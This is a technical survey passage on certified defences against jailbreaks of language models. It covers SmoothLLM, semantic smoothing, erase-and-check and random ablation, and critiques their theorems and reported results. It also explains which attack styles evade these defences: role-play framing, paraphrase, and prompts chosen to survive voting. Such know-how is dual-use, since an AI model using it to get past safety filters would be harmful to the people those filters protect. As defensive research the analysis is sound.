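The average may also include attacks that never worked. The curve gives a success rate of only 30.5% at zero changes and 4.4% at six. If the other 69.5% of attacks had failed from the start, about one in seven of the working attacks survived six changes, so ε for a working attack would be about 0.14. The same calculation then gives an α of at least 0.84, so three copies would guarantee only 93%, and five would be enough for 95%. This is still a cautious estimate, because most copies would have more than six changes in the suffix.

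The choice of mutator matters even more. When the researchers changed a continuous block of characters instead of scattered ones, success levelled off at 4.3%. By their fitted curve, the organisation would need k = 28 to get below 5%, but SmoothLLM changes only 24 characters in the example, so there could be no guarantee at that ε without changing more of the prompt.

### Rewriting the copies

Changing characters damages harmless prompts and does little to disrupt attacks written in plain English. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the majority vote but replaces the character changes with seven kinds of rewriting. The model itself corrects the spelling, puts the verbs in the past tense, substitutes synonyms, translates the prompt into French, summarises it, paraphrases it, or formats it with headings and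 lists.

The best rewrite depends on the prompt. Correcting the spelling disrupts a GCG string but barely changes a PAIR prompt, which usually contains no errors. A summary may drop the story around a harmful request, but it may also drop a detail that an honest user cares about. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrite for each prompt. They rewarded the network when the language model refused an attack or answered a harmless prompt correctly.

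Semantic smoothing was tested by sending the defended models prompts that had been produced to attack the undefended ones. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate from 100% to 2% for GCG, 20% for PAIR and 26% for AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks by repeated variation and selection. SmoothLLM with swaps stopped every GCG attack but let through 46% of the PAIR attacks and 56% of the AutoDAN ones. It also reduced the share of detailed instructions that Vicuna followed from 46.8% to 18.7%, whereas semantic smoothing reduced it only to 44.2%. On Llama 2, semantic smoothing reduced that share more, from 44.7% to 31.1%.

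Each attack success rate comes from only 50 requests, so a measured rate of 20% means ten successes, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The differences between the defences on PAIR and AutoDAN are still large enough to take seriously.

Much of the benefit for harmless prompts comes from the network, which tended to choose summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling or tense changes for harmless prompts. When the system used only summaries, Vicuna followed just 29.1% of the instructions. The network has in effect learned to recognise attacks, so semantic smoothing is partly a trained classifier. The network may choose badly when an attack resembles nothing in its training data.

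Ji and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and one of their examples suggests why providing one would be hard. The attack asks the model to play a character who must commit mail fraud for the plot to progress. The summary is much shorter, but it keeps the fictional character, the need for the crime, and the instruction to begin the answer with "Sure".

Paraphrasing can make an attack more intelligible. One paraphrase turned a GCG string into a request to explain identity theft humorously, using mathematical concepts. The researchers examined 100 such paraphrases, and only 17 had removed the string's effect on the wording. The others contained recognisable tricks, such as asking for a poem or a piece of test code. A rewrite that makes sense of the gibberish may therefore preserve whatever made it work, although the rewritten attacks mostly failed on these models.

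### Disrupting the prompt and then repairing it

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. Their defence damages each copy of the prompt by changing characters or inserting, deleting or replacing words, then repairs it with one of the seven rewrites from semantic smoothing. The model answers each repaired copy. If most responses are refusals, or there is a tie, the user receives one of the refusals. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt.

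The comparison with earlier defences used attacks prepared against undefended models. AutoDAN-Turbo is a newer attack that builds a library of strategies and combines them. The last row for each model gives the share of harmless instructions it followed, such as writing only in lowercase letters. All figures are percentages. The two rewriting defences use the trained network.

| Model and test | No defence | Erase-and-check | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Disrupt-and-Rectify |
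|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B: GCG | 95.2 | 0 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B: PAIR | 98 | 6 | 52 | 22 | 20 |
| Vicuna 7B: AutoDAN-Turbo | 80 | 37 | 52 | 44 | 38 |
| Vicuna 7B: instructions followed | 38.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 35.4 | 36.7 |
| Llama 2 7B: GCG | 49.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B: PAIR | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 2 7B: AutoDAN-Turbo | 31 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B: instructions followed | 36.6 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 30.9 | 33.6 |
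| Qwen2.5 7B: GCG | 19.4 | 10.3 | 12.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: PAIR | 32 | 6 | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: AutoDAN-Turbo | 60 | 34 | 53 | 46 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: instructions followed | 61.6 | 34.4 | 31.3 | 56.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-3.5: PAIR | 56 | 8 | 34 | 24 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5: AutoDAN-Turbo | 64 | 40 | 56 | 38 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5: instructions followed | 63.2 | 47.2 | 44.0 | 58.7 | 61.2 |

Disrupt-and-Rectify beat semantic smoothing in ten of the eleven attack tests and tied in the other. Most of the margins are small. The PAIR figures are all even percentages, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so the largest gap, 24% against 12% on GPT-3.5, would be 12 successes against six. Still, the results favor Disrupt-and-Rectify so consistently that its first stage probably helps a little. Rewriting alone accounts for most of the improvement over SmoothLLM.

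The advantage on harmless prompts is harder to interpret because SmoothLLM normally answers a garbled copy of the prompt, while the new defence answers the original. Robey and colleagues had tried something similar with SmoothLLM and found that its instruction-following score then matched that of the undefended model. Their rule as printed would also return the original response to an attack that had failed on most copies, so the software presumably did something else. If SmoothLLM had answered the original prompt in this comparison too, much of the gap in the table might have disappeared.

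The remaining drop gives a rough idea of how often the new defence refuses harmless prompts. If a prompt that passes the vote gets the model's usual answer, only refusals should lower the score. On Qwen2.5 the score fell from 61.6% to 58.0%, so, apart from some randomness in the answers, the defence must have refused at least 3.6% of the harmless prompts.

Voting itself seems to have contributed little to the protection against GCG. Without the defence, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 49.4% of the time. With 5% disruption, they succeeded 0.5% to 1.0% of the time with two copies and 0% to 0.8% with ten, depending on the type of disruption. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and ten took 7.7, so most users of this defence would be better off with two, at least if GCG were their only concern.

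### What the theorem requires

The word "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about voting. Lin and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a number of independent trials is likely to fall from its expected value. If δ is the chance of failure that a defender will accept, the theorem asks for

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

For a 95% chance of success, δ is 0.05. With ten copies, α must be at least 0.5 + √(2.996/20), or about 0.89.

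The theorem is true. The proof in the appendix starts from a two-sided version of the inequality and loses a factor of 2 on the way, but the one-sided version gives the stated result directly. Lin and colleagues describe the bound as tight and the condition as something that a defence is "required" to meet, though, and neither description is right. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the exact binomial formula shows that a much lower α is enough:

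| Copies | α that the theorem asks for | α that is actually enough for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Impossible | 0.78 |
| 3 | Impossible | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.9997 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

With two copies, the theorem would need an α of 1.37, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the two-copy setting that worked so well in the paper's experiment. An exact calculation requires an α of only 0.78, because the defence fails only if the model answers both copies, and (1 − 0.78)² is just under 0.05.

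Ties also explain why the exact figures go up and down. A defence needs one refusal with two copies but two refusals with three, so adding the third copy makes an attack easier. The same happens when going from ten copies to eleven. A computer can evaluate the exact formula instantly for any realistic number of copies, so there is no practical reason to use the bound.

The theorem also leaves open how a defender can know that α is high enough. Lin and colleagues try to fill this gap by treating α as a function of the share q of the prompt that the defence changes. They assume that

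α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq,

and call L the Lipschitz constant. If α(0) is 0, enough disruption must then push α over the required value.

Lipschitz continuity means that α(q) differs from α(0) by at most Lq, whereas the argument requires α to grow by at least Lq. Suppose that an attack works equally well however many words the defence changes, so that α stays at 0. This constant function is Lipschitz continuous, but it violates the required lower bound for every positive L. The argument must therefore assume that disruption weakens the attack at some minimum rate, which is very nearly what the theorem was supposed to help establish.

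They also use L to explain why the second stage helps, arguing that rewriting changes the prompt further, so the same amount of disruption has a larger effect. But a rewrite can also undo changes, as when a spelling correction restores the original word. Their plot of prompts as points in a space of meanings doesn't fit the explanation well either, because the successful defences had moved the prompts noticeably less far than the failed ones, so what a rewrite removes seems to matter more than how much it changes.

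### When the vote helps the attacker

Majority voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps the defender only when α, the probability that a single changed copy stops the attack, is above one half. At α = 0.4, a single copy stops the attack 40% of the time, but a majority vote among eleven copies stops it only about 25% of the time, and a vote among 101 copies only about 2%. A defender who adds copies because an attack keeps succeeding can therefore make the attack more likely to succeed.

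Lin and colleagues report what looks like such a case. They ran PAIR against Vicuna, swapped 10% of the characters in each of ten copies and took a vote. The attack still succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 98% without a defence. If α were the same for every prompt, the 72% rate would imply an α of about 0.36, and a single changed copy would have let through only about 64% of attacks. Replacing words instead of swapping characters lowered the success rate to 50%.

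A defender can choose a threshold other than a majority. Suppose the model refuses 40% of the copies of an attack and 2% of the copies of a harmless prompt. If the system refuses a prompt when the model refuses at least three of eleven copies, it stops the attack 88% of the time and wrongly refuses the harmless prompt about 0.1% of the time. If a single refusal is enough, it stops the attack 99.6% of the time but refuses the harmless prompt 20% of the time. A vote can separate attacks from harmless prompts whenever their refusal rates lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so the defender has to measure both rates.

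No bar helps when α is close to 0, because the attack then works in nearly every copy.

### Tests on newer models

Most of the figures so far come from models released between 2022 and 2024, and undefended models have improved a lot since then. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of many models, scores resistance to PAIR on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o scored 5, GPT-5 scored 75 and Claude 4.5 scored 96. Qwen3.5 9B, small enough to run on a good personal computer, scored 98. But progress is uneven, and Gemini 3 scored only 20. We can infer very little about any of these models from an α measured on Vicuna.

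*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It uses 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, mostly role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios in fluent English. It tests them on six freely available models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, first without a defence and then with several, including SmoothLLM with ten copies and semantic smoothing with seven.

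Without a defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56, so the average attack success rate was 13.3%. The average rose slightly with both defences, to 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing. The largest change was on Phi-4, where SmoothLLM raised the rate from 24% to 38%. On Granite the rate fell from 56% to 49%, which could easily be chance.

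Pratap and colleagues predicted this pattern before looking at the results. They argue that a role-play scenario has no separate suffix, since the whole prompt carries the attack, and that a few wrong letters don't change what the scenario means. Breaking the attack would then take more changes (k) than SmoothLLM makes (M). In the formula for α, the sum from k to M has no terms, so α is 0 and the vote repeats the model's original decision.

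This explains why the defence didn't help, but not why Phi-4 got worse. If the vote had only repeated the original decisions, the rate would have stayed at 24%. At least 14 prompts that Phi-4 had refused must have succeeded after SmoothLLM changed them. Either the garbled prompts no longer triggered the refusals Phi-4 was trained to give, or Phi-4 refused the originals only some of the time, which the undefended test couldn't show because it used a single response to each.

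The rise may also be partly luck. Its p-value is about 0.03 by the test that Pratap and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, but they compared 30 combinations of model and defence without adjusting for multiple comparisons. One or two p-values that low would not be surprising even if no defence had any effect. It is safer to conclude that neither smoothing method gave detectable protection against these prompts. The study also didn't measure how often the defences refused harmless prompts.

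The prompts had been circulating publicly, so most of the models had probably learned to refuse many of them. New attacks can still often succeed, and SmoothLLM may not help much against them either. In *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026), it reduced the success rate of a multi-message attack on GPT-4o only from 93% to 85%.

### What kind of promise this is

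Robey and colleagues call their result a certificate, but they also say that SmoothLLM and the randomised smoothing used for images are "not directly comparable". An image certificate is based on how the classifier behaves on noisy copies of the picture, which a defender can sample. It covers any small enough change, even one that no attacker has thought of. Researchers have proved similar results for text, with a limit on the number of changed tokens.

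SmoothLLM guarantees that the vote will stop an attack suffix with a certain probability if the suffix is k-unstable or (k, ε)-unstable. The guarantee therefore depends on a property of the attack, and the defender can't require an attacker to use a fragile suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted numbers apply only to one combination of model, attack and mutator, and that a defender has to fit them again for any other.

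A defender can measure α directly for a prompt that has already arrived, without assuming anything about suffixes. If the model refuses all ten copies, the confidence interval that Pratap and colleagues use has a lower bound of 0.69 for that prompt's α. But this result only predicts what would happen if somebody resent the same prompt, which the defence has already refused.

For attacks in general, the defender can test a large sample and count how many succeed. If 300 recent attacks all fail against the complete defence, including the vote, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of attacks from the same source would succeed. This is useful evidence about the attacks in circulation, and it requires neither the binomial formula nor Hoeffding's inequality. It stops applying when attackers change their methods, and an attacker who knows about the vote has good reason to look for prompts with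 a low α. Adaptive tests are needed to measure how well these defences hold up then.

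## Proving guarantees against a limited number of changed tokens

Some certificates specify a set of changes to a prompt, such as any 20 tokens added to the end, and prove that none of them can change the detector's verdict. Unlike SmoothLLM's guarantee, these certificates don't depend on the attack being fragile. It is hard to cover enough changes to be useful while still letting harmless prompts through.

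### Erasing tokens until the request appears

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check. This method uses a safety filter, which can be any program that labels a text harmful or harmless. Erase-and-check removes up to d tokens from the prompt in every allowed way, runs the filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

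For example, an attacker might add six meaningless tokens to "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" so that the filter no longer flags it. Once erase-and-check has removed the last six tokens, the filter sees the bare request again. The guarantee takes three lines to prove:

1. Let P be a harmful request that the filter flags, and let the attacker add at most d tokens to it.
2. Erase-and-check tries every allowed removal of up to d tokens, so one of its remainders is P itself.
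3. The filter flags P, so erase-and-check flags the attacker's prompt.

This works for any choice of added tokens, including ones that nobody has tried yet. If the filter's verdicts are partly random and it flags P with probability p, erase-and-check flags the attacked version with probability at least p. A defender can therefore measure the guaranteed detection rate without running a single attack, by testing the filter on plain harmful requests. Llama 2, instructed to act as the filter, flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public collection. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the job, flagged all 120 AdvBench requests that they had kept out of its training. (A perfect score on 120 requests is still compatible with a true rate of about 97.5%.)

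The number of texts to check depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. The table gives this number for a prompt of n tokens, including the attacker's.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Texts to check | n = 100, d = 6 | n = 100, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 | 586 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) | 1.3 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |

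Defending against scattered attacks takes too long unless the prompt is very short or d is very small. On harmless prompts averaging 14 tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt to try every removal of up to two scattered tokens, 4.6 seconds for up to four and 28 seconds for up to six.

The guarantee covers only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged every text would have a perfect certified score. Accuracy on harmless prompts therefore matters just as much. When the filter removed up to 30 tokens from the end, the Llama 2 version passed more than 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version more than 98%. When it removed one block of tokens, the DistilBERT version wrongly flagged two of 120 harmless prompts. The DistilBERT version did well partly because Kumar and colleagues had trained it on fragments of harmless prompts, labelled as harmless.

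These false-alarm rates may not carry over to longer prompts. ChatGPT wrote the safe test prompts, and they were so short that raising the limit from 10 removed tokens to 30 added few new texts to check. For a pasted contract of 2,000 tokens, removing every possible block of up to 20 tokens would leave the filter about 40,000 texts to classify, and wrongly classifying any one of them as harmful would cause a false alarm. Because the method relies on the containment relation, it would also flag a harmless prompt that quotes a threat.

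Erasing tokens helps against real attacks. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the DistilBERT filter with a version of GCG, adding 20 tokens was enough to make the filter pass every harmful request. Checking a random 30% of the prompts left after erasing tokens caught over 90% of these attacks, although the proof requires checking all of them.

Much of the guarantee's strength comes from needing the filter to flag only one of the texts left after erasing. If the detector instead took a majority vote among the same texts, an attacker could add more than d/2 tokens to the end. About half the texts or more would then still contain some of the added tokens, and the filter might pass all of those. With d = 20, a vote can certify at most 10 added tokens, whereas erase-and-check certifies 20.

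However, the proof applies only if the attacker leaves the original request intact. If they also replace one of its words, no remainder equals P.

### Showing the filter a few tokens at a time

Random ablation can handle replaced tokens by hiding most of the input, running the filter on what is left, repeating this with different random selections and taking the majority verdict. Levine and Feizi (2019) developed it in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* for images in which an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. The guarantee can be calculated in the same way for a prompt of n tokens if the filter sees k of them at a time.

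Suppose that an attacker replaces R of the n tokens. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the visible tokens, and C(n − R, k) of them miss every replaced token. For those selections the filter sees exactly the same text as it would have seen before the attack, so its verdict can't change. The attack can affect only the other selections, whose share is

Δ = 1 − C(n − R, k) / C(n, k).

The share of selections that get a particular verdict can therefore change by at most Δ. If there are two possible verdicts and the majority verdict's share is greater than 1/2 + Δ, that share stays above 1/2 after the attack, so the decision doesn't change.

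No share can exceed 1, so a certificate is possible only when Δ is below 1/2. If the filter receives 20 tokens of a 100-token prompt, Δ is 0.200 for one replaced token, 0.362 for two, 0.492 for three and 0.597 for four, so the certified radius is at most 3. If it receives only five tokens, Δ is 0.480 for 12 replacements and 0.509 for 13, so the radius is at most 12.

| Visible tokens out of 100 | Largest possible radius | Majority share needed for that radius |
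|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 98.0% |
| 10 | 6 | 97.8% |
| 20 | 3 | 99.2% |
| 30 | 1 | 80.0% |
| 50 | 0 | – |

For a single replaced token, Δ is k/n, so a majority vote can't certify anything if the filter receives half the prompt or more. Longer prompts don't help if that share stays the same. With a filter that receives 5% of the tokens, the vote can certify at most 13 replacements at any prompt length.

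The defender also has to estimate the majority's share from a sample of copies. To certify three replacements with 20 visible tokens, the share must be above 99.2%. Even if every sampled copy gets the same verdict, it takes about 570 copies to establish this with 99% confidence, compared with the eight that JailGuard uses.

This method works well on images of handwritten digits. With 45 of 784 pixels visible, Levine and Feizi's classifier was right about 97% of the time, and for more than half the images, no change to eight or fewer pixels could alter its answer. Scattered pixels can show the rough shape of a digit, but five random tokens from a prompt might be "the", "could", "recipe", "a" and a comma, which show very little about what the user wants.

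### Certified Semantic Smoothing

One possible remedy is to train the language model to read fragments. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, with a defence called Certified Semantic Smoothing. The defence makes copies of the prompt and, in each one, hides a random selection of the user's tokens by stopping the model from paying attention to them. Hiding tokens rather than deleting them keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions. The model always sees the developer's instructions and the formatting around the user's message, which the attacker can't alter. The defence refuses or answers according to the majority of the model's responses to the copies.

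Before using the defence, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on prompts labelled safe or harmful, hiding a different share of the tokens each time, so that it learned to classify prompts correctly from only some of their tokens.

With 70% of the user's tokens visible, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, TAP's from 68.9% to 0.8%, and AutoDAN's from 72.1% to 1.5%. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% for the undefended model and 74.3% for SmoothLLM. The comparison doesn't include the fine-tuned model without hidden tokens, so the additional safety training may account for part of the improvement.

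Cheng and colleagues' guarantee is much less convincing. They report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens for GCG with 70% of the tokens visible. But at that setting a single replaced token is visible in 70% of the copies, so Δ is 0.7 and a majority vote can't certify even one replacement.

The printed theorem contains an error. Let ρ be the probability that all the replaced tokens are hidden, so that ρ = 1 − Δ, and let p_A and p_B be the shares of the leading verdict and the runner-up. The theorem requires

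p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ.

In the worst case, the attack lowers p_A by 1 − ρ and raises p_B by the same amount, so p_A must exceed p_B by more than 2(1 − ρ). The paper's proof ends with this condition, which Levine and Feizi had also derived, but then describes it as the inequality in the theorem. The thresholds in the two inequalities differ by exactly 1, and the algorithm uses the weaker inequality.

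With only two verdicts, p_B is 1 − p_A and the printed condition reduces to p_A > Δ. This guarantees that some copies still get the original verdict after the attack, but not that a majority do. Suppose the filter sees 20 of 100 tokens in each copy and the copies split 51% to 49%. The printed condition certifies the verdict against three replacements, since Δ is then 0.492, which is less than 0.51. But a single replaced token is visible in a fifth of the copies. If those copies were all in the majority and the replacement changes their verdicts, the 51% falls to 31%.

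The radii that Cheng and colleagues report are too large even for the printed condition. With their 100,000 copies, 99.9% confidence and 70% of the tokens visible, the condition allows a radius of at most 7, even if every copy gets the same verdict. Their average is about twice that, and a separate test gives a median of 8. There must be a further error in the calculation or the reporting. The paper also misreports its results in places, for example by giving SmoothLLM's average radius of 4.2 tokens as its certified accuracy.

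The next table compares the reported median radius with the largest radius that the correct condition allows. The last column is the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score about 25%.

| Share of tokens visible | Reported median radius | Largest radius a majority vote can certify | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
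| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The model can therefore barely answer questions at the settings that allow a useful radius. A separate filter would avoid this problem, because the model could answer the complete prompt once the filter had passed it. But the filter would still have to recognise harmful requests from a small part of their text.

The certificate also covers only replaced tokens, although the paper's description of the attacker includes insertions and deletions. The proof compares two prompts of the same length position by position. Adding a word at the start of a prompt shifts every later token, which could count as changing nearly all of them. A GCG attack also adds tokens, at the end of the prompt.

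### Flagging a prompt on very little evidence

The condition p_A > Δ is nearly correct for a different kind of detector, which flags a prompt if even a tiny share of its copies look harmful. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) analyse such a detector in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. Its threshold, τ, is 0.000046, so it flags a prompt if the filter would flag more than about one copy in 22,000.

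To make a copy, the detector either hides each token with probability β or replaces it with a random one. Consider hiding first. The probability that all R of the attacker's tokens are hidden is β to the power R, so if the filter flags a share p of the copies before the attack, it flags at least

p − (1 − βᴿ)

afterwards. The certificate holds if this is at least τ.

Chen and colleagues show how to calculate the best possible bound for a defender who knows only p. They consider the least helpful filter that flags a share p of the copies. This filter first flags the copies that the attack makes impossible or unlikely. If those make up less than p, it must also flag some copies that survive the attack, and these make up the guaranteed share. For hidden tokens, this gives the formula above. Random replacement gives a slightly better bound for the same p, but the advantage almost disappears with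 a vocabulary as large as a language model's.

They tested this on 50 AdvBench requests with β = 0.1. With GPT-4o as the filter, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens for random replacement and 2.00 for hiding. With Llama 3 8B it was 1.54 and 1.82, and with Vicuna 7B it was about 1. No filter could have done much better at this setting. Certifying one changed token requires p to be just over 90%. Two tokens require 99%, three 99.9% and four 99.99%, and five can't be certified.

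The low threshold is essential. In a test on six combinations of filter and method, raising it to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero. With β = 0.1, a changed token appears in 90% of the copies, so an attack could change the verdict on all of those.

Such a sensitive detector could easily flag harmless prompts. For example, about 9% of the copies of "How do I make a bomb shelter?" hide "shelter" and leave "bomb" visible. If the filter flags one in a thousand of those, the prompt is over the threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using harmless prompts from a public benchmark, and they acknowledge that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false-positive rate.

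The detector would also be expensive to run. The certificate applies to the exact share of all possible copies that the filter flags, which a live system can only estimate. If an attack has pushed that share down to the threshold, a system that checks 1,000 copies has less than a 5% chance of finding even one flagged copy. A 95% chance takes about 65,000 copies. That would cost about $80 per prompt at the price Zhang and colleagues paid for JailGuard's variants, although a filter that answers in one word should cost less.

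Limiting the noise to the end of the prompt gives larger radii. In another test, Chen and colleagues left the first ten tokens of each request unchanged, added padding to the end, and altered each later token with probability 0.25. The average radius for Llama 3 was 6.57 tokens with hiding and 6.41 with random replacement. These figures count replacements within a region of fixed size, so they don't mean that the filter can withstand every six-token suffix.

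### Insertions, deletions and images

Deleting tokens instead of hiding them allows guarantees against insertions and deletions too. For example, random deletion can reduce both "Please call me tomorrow" and "Please do call me tomorrow" to "call tomorrow", which the classifier labels the same way in both cases. The more often two texts are reduced to the same fragments, the less their classifications can differ. The distance between the texts is measured by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other.

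Earlier versions of this method deleted the same share of words from every text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share from longer texts, which usually contain more words than a classifier needs. In one set of restaurant and shop reviews averaging 134 words, it deletes 90% of the words from texts of average length or less and about 95% from a text twice the average length. An average-length text and one twice as long therefore both keep about 13 words.

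For these reviews, the classifier predicted a rating from one to five stars. The average certified radius rose from 0.75 words with a fixed deletion rate to 0.99. Accuracy was 57%, compared with 69% for the same type of classifier without smoothing. Over four tasks, which also included detecting spam and unreliable news, the average radius increased by more than 50%.

Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by around ten million, so this increase amounts to only about four more edits.

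Huang and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, which are likely to be harder because many different words in a review show whether the customer was happy, whereas a harmful request may depend on one or two. The certificate would also do little against prompt injection, since a hidden instruction is usually longer than a few words. They themselves call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning.

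Many models also accept images, and certifying text and images separately doesn't protect against an attacker who changes both. Suppose the filter flags 80% of the copies and the threshold is 50%. If changes to the text or the image alone can lower this share by at most 20 points, it stays at 60% or higher and each certificate holds. An attacker who changes both might still lower it to 40%, which is below the threshold.

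*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate for changes to both an image and its text. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, randomly replaces tokens in the text, and calculates the worst combined effect of changing both. The paper tests it on memes whose picture and caption were each acceptable alone but offensive together.

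For tokens added to the end, the joint certificate covered 3.07 tokens on average, compared with 3.26 for a certificate that assumed an unchanged image. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the joint certificate averaged only 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02, so it gave most examples no protection against even one changed token. These averages come from 100 examples for which at least one of the methods had certified something. Each example took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor.

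The detector used the same threshold of 0.000046, so it passed a prompt only if the filter judged more than 99.995% of its copies safe. When Delattre and colleagues attacked it within the certified limits, the filter apparently judged about 74% of the copies safe on average. The guarantee held because the threshold was so strict. A majority vote would have let many of these attacks through.

### Certifying a wrong verdict

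A certificate guarantees that a verdict stays the same, whether or not it is right. Faint noise in a photograph nearly always leaves the correct verdict unchanged, but changing one word in a prompt can alter it. For example, a detector should flag "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", but not the same request with "cake" in place of "bomb". Assuming that "bomb" is a single token, a certificate for even one replacement in the first prompt would prove that the detector also flags the second.

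If K is the smallest number of tokens someone would have to change to remove a request's harmful meaning, a detector that is right about every nearby prompt can have a radius of at most K − 1. Chen and colleagues call this limit the Human Bound. From their own reading of the 50 AdvBench requests, they put its average at 2.12 tokens. GPT-4o's average radius of 2.02 is therefore close to the maximum for a correct detector, and a much larger average would be a sign of false alarms.

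The formula for hidden tokens leads to the same limit. A correct filter shouldn't flag a copy in which all K important tokens are hidden, so p is at most 1 − βᴷ. Certifying R replacements requires p to be at least 1 − βᴿ + τ. Both conditions can hold only if R is less than K. If a filter is certified for K or more replacements, it must flag some copies that contain nothing harmful.

Added text can also change the correct verdict. Chen and colleagues give the example of adding "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous" to a harmful request, which arguably makes it harmless. Erase-and-check would still flag the combined prompt, as its theorem guarantees. In the test that left the first ten tokens unchanged, setting β to 1 made the certified radius infinite because the detector ignored the rest of the prompt. Comparing different detectors' radii is therefore useful only alongside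 their false-positive rates.

Wrong verdicts on attacks are more dangerous. If a jailbreak gets a "harmless" verdict on every copy, a majority vote can certify that verdict, which shows only that a few edits wouldn't make the detector flag the attack. Researchers can exclude such cases when they calculate certified accuracy because they know which test prompts are harmful, but a live system has no such labels for the prompts it receives.

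### Attacks with no clean original

The certificates for harmful prompts all start from a request that the filter flags and cover the prompts near it. A live detector receives only the finished prompt, not the original request, but it can still calculate a certificate around that prompt. If a majority vote classifies a prompt as harmless with a radius of 3, every version with up to three replaced tokens would also be classified as harmless. The attacker therefore can't have made the prompt by replacing three or fewer tokens in a request that the detector would have flagged.

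That rules out only one way of producing an attack. An attacker could also write a film script in which a character explains how to cheat in online exams, without starting from a flagged request. The script might share almost no tokens with the nearest plain request, which would put the distance between them in the hundreds. Erase-and-check can handle a large distance if the attacker has only added a block of text within its limit, but the plain request must still appear word for word.

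The test results fit this explanation. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on Vicuna, erase-and-check stopped every GCG attack, which leaves the plain request intact, but let through 37% of AutoDAN-Turbo's newly written prompts. The theorem doesn't cover those prompts, so their success doesn't contradict it. It doesn't cover most paraphrases either, since they can keep the request's full meaning while replacing nearly every token.

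## Working out what can be guaranteed under paraphrase

"Can you recommend a book about the Romans?" and "I'd like to read about ancient Rome, where should I start?" make the same request but share hardly any words. A certificate that holds for only a few changed tokens can't cover both. Researchers can prove weaker guarantees for paraphrases, but each proof relies on an assumption about synonyms, a rewriting model or how the attacker chooses the wording.

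### Why counting changed tokens isn't enough

Random ablation, which shows a filter k of a prompt's n tokens at a time and takes a vote, has a limit that is easy to calculate. A majority vote can certify R replaced tokens only if Δ, the share of selections that include a replaced token, is below one half. The chance that all k visible tokens miss the replaced ones is at most (1 − R/n)ᵏ, so a certificate needs

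(1 − R/n)ᵏ > 1/2.

R/n must therefore be less than 1 − 2^(−1/k), which is always below ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. A filter given 20 tokens can cover changes to at most 3.4% of the prompt, and one given five can cover at most 13%. Even a filter given a single token, which carries almost no information about the prompt's subject, can't cover a paraphrase that changes half the prompt's tokens.

A larger radius wouldn't solve this. Replacing even one word can make a harmful request harmless, so a certificate large enough to cover paraphrases would also force the detector to flag a vast number of harmless prompts. A useful guarantee has to cover prompts with the same meaning, however many tokens they share.

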